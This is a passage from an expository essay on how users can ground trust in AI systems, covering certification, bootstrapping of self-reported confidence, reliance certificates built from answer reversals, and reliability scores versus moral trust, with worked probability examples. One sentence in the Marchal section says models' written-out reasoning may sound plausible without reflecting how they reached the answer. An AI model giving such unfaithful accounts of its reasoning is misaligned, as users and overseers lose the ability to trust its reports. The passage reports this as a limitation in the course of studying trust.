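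In later work, Durán replaces the list with three kinds of *reliability indicator*. They cover the system's technical performance, the scientific practice behind it, and the debate and independent testing that its results go through before a community accepts them. Durán and Pozzi acknowledge that people will rarely have all the relevant indicators and may be influenced too much by the few they have. They call this the "tyranny of the few", and say that nobody yet knows how many indicators are enough. For example, a programmer who has only seen one benchmark score and heard two colleagues' stories may give them too much weight.

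### Certification

Few users could gather this evidence themselves. A police officer who operates a rescue robot can't review the work of the hundreds of developers who may have contributed to its software. She could ask an expert, but Schmidt and Blatt point out that non-experts struggle to tell which experts to trust, and that individual experts vary. They conclude that most users and most people affected by a system must depend on *certifiers*, institutions that assess systems against recognised standards and whose own work is scrutinised by other experts.

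Certifiers need information from the developers, so Schmidt and Blatt want developers to give them a "construction model" that describes the system's main parts, how the parts work together, the problems the developers expect in use and what they have done about them. This is much less than a full explanation of each output, but it means computational reliabilism can't avoid the demand for transparency altogether. The certifiers would also assess how people use the system and what training they get, perhaps in something like a clinical trial, because the user is part of the process that has to be reliable.

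A certificate is only as informative as the certifier is selective. Suppose 60% of the coding assistants on the market meet a standard, and a certifier passes 95% of those and 10% of the rest. The chance that a certified assistant meets the standard is

0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10) ≈ 0.93

If the certifier passed every assistant, the chance would still be 60%, and the certificate would tell the programmer nothing.

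Users therefore need some reason to trust the certifier. Schmidt and Blatt think people usually have one in liberal democracies, where free speech lets critics expose misconduct. Exposure can take a long time, though. Durán and Pozzi mention a woman in Britain who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without a medical qualification, and whose patients very probably trusted her. The argument for certification concerns what users need, and Schmidt and Blatt offer no evidence that existing certifiers provide it for AI.

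General-purpose assistants are harder to certify. A radiation map serves one purpose, while a language model may diagnose a bug, summarise a contract and suggest a dose of medicine within an hour. A certifier can't test every use. If the maker updates the model next week, the certificate no longer describes the system in use.

### Why a system can't vouch for itself

A user without a certificate might ask the system how reliable it is. Using a source's own outputs to establish that the source is reliable is called *bootstrapping*. Roxanne, the driver who checks her fuel gauge only against itself, is the standard example. Her mistake is easy to see in terms of probability. A statement favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first:

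odds after = odds before × P(statement | good assistant) / P(statement | poor assistant)

Suppose the programmer thinks her assistant is equally likely to be a good one, which is right 80% of the time, or a poor one, which is right 50% of the time. She asks how often it is right, and it says 80%. If the poor assistant would say the same, the likelihood ratio is 1, and she learns nothing about which one she has, however many times she asks.

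Now suppose she gives it 20 bugs that she has already solved, and it diagnoses 16 correctly. The ratio is

(0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴) / 0.5²⁰ ≈ 47

She can now be about 98% sure that she has the good assistant. The test is informative because the poor assistant would probably have done worse.

If an assistant states 90% confidence in each of 1,000 diagnoses, it has made 1,000 claims about its own accuracy, and none of them confirms the others. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, note that researchers can show that stated confidence predicts correctness only if they have an independent way to tell which answers are correct. Once they have shown this, the figures can give users good grounds for trust on similar tasks, though those grounds come partly from the researchers' test.

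A developer's own test of the assistant on already solved bugs isn't bootstrapping, because the test could have shown that the assistant was poor. The programmer still has to consider whether the developer would have published a bad result.

A system's statements can, however, give a user reason to distrust it. If an assistant says in one conversation that line 47 alone causes a bug, and in the next that line 80 alone causes it, at least one diagnosis is wrong. The programmer can see this without knowing the true cause.

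### A certificate for a single recommendation

Vardi and Sedoc use such inconsistencies to assess recommendations that nobody can mark as right or wrong. Their example is whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. They define *epistemic warrant* as the range of situations in which a recommendation has support. Warrant is therefore a property of the recommendation and doesn't depend on what the user knows about it. The original question sets the *focal context* (college students). A *refinement* is a narrower context, such as engineering students, and an *extension* is a broader or related one, such as high-school students.

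Nobody can observe this warrant directly, so Vardi and Sedoc estimate it with a *reliance certificate*. The model first chooses between the two options. Another model then writes variations on the question, and the first model answers them all. The certificate has four tiers of tests, and the model fails a tier if it reverses its choice even once.

| Tier | What changes | Extra queries | Category if the first reversal is here |
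|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 10 | No Warrant |
| 1 | The order of the options, the wording, or "better" to "worse" | About 4 | No Warrant |
| 2 | The context becomes narrower | 8 | Conditional Warrant |
| 3 | The context becomes broader or shifts to a related one | 8 | Basic Warrant |

A recommendation that passes every tier gets Strong Warrant. When a question asks which option is worse instead of which is better, a consistent model has to name the other option, so a model that always picks the first option or repeats the same word will fail.

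The user can tell from the category what to find out next. If a laptop recommendation has Conditional Warrant, she should ask what kind of student will use the laptop. A reversal isn't always a fault in the model, since the options may be nearly equal.

#### How they tested it

The warrant cannot be observed, so Vardi and Sedoc looked for patterns they would expect if the certificate measured it. They first tested the variations and found that most of the 18 participants classified 23 of the 24 variations as the intended type.

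They then used ten sets of four questions, with one question from each category in every set. Experts in fields such as hiring and hospitality had written the questions or confirmed the categories. For all six models, the average certificate never fell from one expert category to the next, and the upward trend was statistically significant for five. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the experts' exact category 60% of the time and GPT-4.1 nano 30%. Randomly shuffling the experts' labels within each set would give 25%, so the certificate is not very informative when the model is weak.

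In the main test, seven models answered 100 everyday and professional questions, and about 21 people independently answered each one. People agreed more on questions where the certificate was stronger. The correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 and was significant for six of the seven models. It remained after Vardi and Sedoc adjusted for how long people took to answer, which suggests that it wasn't just due to some questions being easier. The first three tiers accounted for most of the correlation. Separating Basic from Strong Warrant added no significant information about agreement for any model, though few recommendations were in the Basic category.

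Agreement among people is a poor proxy for correctness. When asked whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy, 22 people split 14 to 8, though most energy researchers would readily say coal.

#### Comparison with stated confidence

Vardi and Sedoc also asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Confidence tended to rise with certificate category, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.64, but the two often didn't match. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini both gave 100% confidence when asked whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 tickets for a 1,000-seat venue, yet both reversed their answers when asked again. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave only 45% confidence in its choice between Spanish and Russian as the more useful language to learn, but it kept that choice in every test.

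The certificate also helped predict agreement among people beyond what stated confidence predicted. The improvement was significant for five models but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that best matched the experts, so stated confidence may already contain much of this information in stronger models. A certificate requires about 30 extra queries, compared with one for a confidence figure.

#### Stable and wrong

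A recommendation can pass every test and still be wrong. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge this and describe a "stubborn" model that gives Strong Warrant to everything it recommends. A model with a fixed bias or a false belief will repeat its mistake no matter how often someone rephrases the question.

They start from the philosophical idea that a belief has better standing if it is *safe*, meaning that it could not easily have been false. A safe belief would stay true in similar circumstances, but the certificate checks only whether the recommendation stays the same, which it can do even if it is wrong.

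Stability is evidence that a recommendation is right only if wrong recommendations are less stable than right ones. Suppose 70 out of 100 recommendations are right. If 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones pass the stability tests, 56 right and 9 wrong recommendations pass, so a passing recommendation has an 86% chance of being right. If the wrong ones come from a fixed misconception and 80% of them pass too, the chance is 70%, the same as before the tests. The user needs some questions with known answers to find out which case applies.

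The expert questions provide a little of this evidence. On 30 of them, the experts had named the better option, and every recommendation with a certificate above No Warrant agreed with them. This is encouraging, but even 30 correct recommendations out of 30 would be compatible with an error rate of almost 10%, and some models received such certificates on far fewer questions. The experts also wrote or chose questions they could answer clearly, whereas the certificate is meant for questions nobody can answer clearly.

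The certificate is therefore better evidence of weak support than of strong support. It can also miss a refinement that would have reversed the answer, which always makes a recommendation look better supported than it is. Vardi and Sedoc suggest that organisations let people add variations from their own knowledge, and that they treat the result as one consideration among several, with more checking when the stakes are high.

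### Does trust need more than reliability?

All of this evidence concerns whether a system will perform well. Dorsch and Deroy (2024) argue in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* that giving users this information would be enough, and that people shouldn't look in AI for the extra factor, such as goodwill, that separates trust from reliance.

Dorsch and Deroy understand moral trust as expecting someone to do the right thing for the right reasons. They argue that today's AI systems can follow rules but can't act for the right reasons, because the systems neither understand moral norms as norms nor feel motivated by them. Calling these systems trustworthy therefore encourages people to treat them as something they aren't.

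Their more original claim is that moral machines wouldn't help anyway. They discuss the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child mistreatment to predict how likely welfare services are to become involved in the long term. An investigation is mandatory if the score is above a certain threshold. Otherwise a human screener decides whether to investigate, so she needs to know when the score is accurate. Replacing the tool with a morally perfect person wouldn't help her know this, because a good person can misjudge which children are at risk.

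Dorsch and Deroy think moral trust is useful when someone's ability is unknown. You might let your partner cut your hair for the first time because you know they care about you and will be careful. When a system has learned from cases with known outcomes, people can instead measure how well it does. Dorsch and Deroy propose that the screening tool give a second score for its own reliability, so that the screener can distinguish an 18 out of 20 with 80% confidence from one with 20%. They also want the tool to explain its reliability score, for example by showing how it would change if a parent's recent drug charges were not in the file.

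The proposal depends on which figure the system reports. Dorsch and Deroy's main example is the *F1 score*, which they treat as a measure of the system's confidence in a result. But F1 summarises performance over a whole set of cases. It combines *precision*, the share of a system's answers of one kind that are right, with *recall*, the share of the cases of that kind that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

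Suppose again that the assistant names a common bug whenever it is wrong. Of its 920 diagnoses of common bugs, 720 are right, as are all 80 of its diagnoses of rare ones. Its F1 score is 0.84 for common bugs but only 0.57 for rare ones, because it misses 120 rare bugs. A programmer who read these scores as confidence figures would doubt the diagnoses of rare bugs, which are always right, and prefer the diagnoses of common bugs, which are right 78% of the time. Dorsch and Deroy also mention systems that estimate a probability for each case. Those estimates suit their purpose much better, if they are calibrated.

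A published commentary on their paper objects more broadly that a user can't tell from reliability scores whether the training data are out of date, whether they represent people like her, or whether someone chose the scores that made the system look best. Every new case also differs somewhat from the cases used to calculate the score. The commentary concludes that morally trustworthy AI, if anyone could build it, might still have a small role. It adds that the role might be larger for general-purpose models, because their benchmark scores are little guide to their performance on any particular task.

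The objection refutes the claim that scores are enough. It gives less support to the claim that users need moral machines, because a well-meaning assistant might not know that its data were out of date either. People can answer most of these questions by providing better information. General-purpose models do limit how far the argument applies, but Dorsch and Deroy had already restricted it to systems trained on data with known answers. The argument applies only partly to a coding assistant, since tests can be used to check a patch but not an opinion about how to organise a program.

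Moral trust also applies to the people involved. Durán and Pozzi describe the view that trust in AI is really trust in its designers and developers. The programmer relies on the maker not to degrade the assistant secretly and on the certifier not to sell certificates. If either did so, she could reasonably feel betrayed, and she could not have foreseen it from a reliability score.

### Signalling what one can do

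Karen Jones's account of trustworthiness suggests a requirement between bare reliability and good motives. In 1996, she described trust as partly an expectation that the trusted person will be moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. Her later idea of rich trustworthiness adds that the person signals what others can count on her for. A colleague who is excellent with databases but hopeless with parallel code is much more useful if she says so.

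If Dorsch and Deroy are right, an assistant can't be moved by the thought that a programmer is counting on it. It can still signal to the programmer when to rely on it. The assistant that shows a green light for common bugs and an amber one for rare bugs does what Jones's colleague does, though without her reasons. The assistant with the uniform tone is just as reliable but gives no such signal. One can therefore accept that moral trust in AI is a mistake and still think that a system should give its users more than good average reliability.

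The signal also has to reach someone who can read it. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, propose conditions that cover more of this exchange. They work at Google, mostly at Google DeepMind, and they are concerned with AI agents that search for, assess and produce knowledge with little supervision. They think such an agent deserves trust as a source of knowledge if it meets three conditions:

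1. *Demonstrable competence.* The agent passes agreed thresholds for its field before wide release, and can distinguish established facts from inference, opinion and speculation. It also has to keep its knowledge current, for example by revising related beliefs when it learns that there is a new pope.
2. *Falsifiability.* The agent gives an account of its evidence and reasoning that others can check, and states the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold.
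3. *Epistemically virtuous behaviour.* The agent is truthful, admits the limits of its knowledge and revises its claims when the evidence changes.

Marchal and colleagues mean the third condition functionally, although it sounds like a demand for moral character. An agent meets it by reliably behaving as it describes, whatever the agent's inner states are. Dorsch and Deroy could accept that, although they would probably object to calling it virtue.

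Marchal and colleagues also propose secure digital credentials that identify an agent's developer, its model version and its main training data. These would help with certification by letting a user check whether she is using the certified version. Marchal and colleagues warn that similar records of who made what could expose people to surveillance.

These are proposals, and Marchal and colleagues admit that current systems fall short of them. For example, the reasoning that models write out may be plausible without reflecting how they reached the answer. Such an account gives a user no better grounds for trust than fluent prose gave Gus.

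A statement of what would prove the answer wrong is more useful, because the user can test it without believing anything else the assistant says. Suppose the assistant blames an off-by-one error and adds that, if it is right, printing the loop's counter will show that the loop never reaches the last item. If the last item appears, the diagnosis is wrong. If it doesn't, the programmer has better grounds than before, but not proof, since another fault could have the same effect. For a diagnosis with a 40% chance of being right, and a prediction that would also come true for one in five wrong diagnoses, the chance rises to

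0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.77

With a decision threshold of 75%, one printed line is enough for her to apply a fix that she would otherwise have needed to check further.
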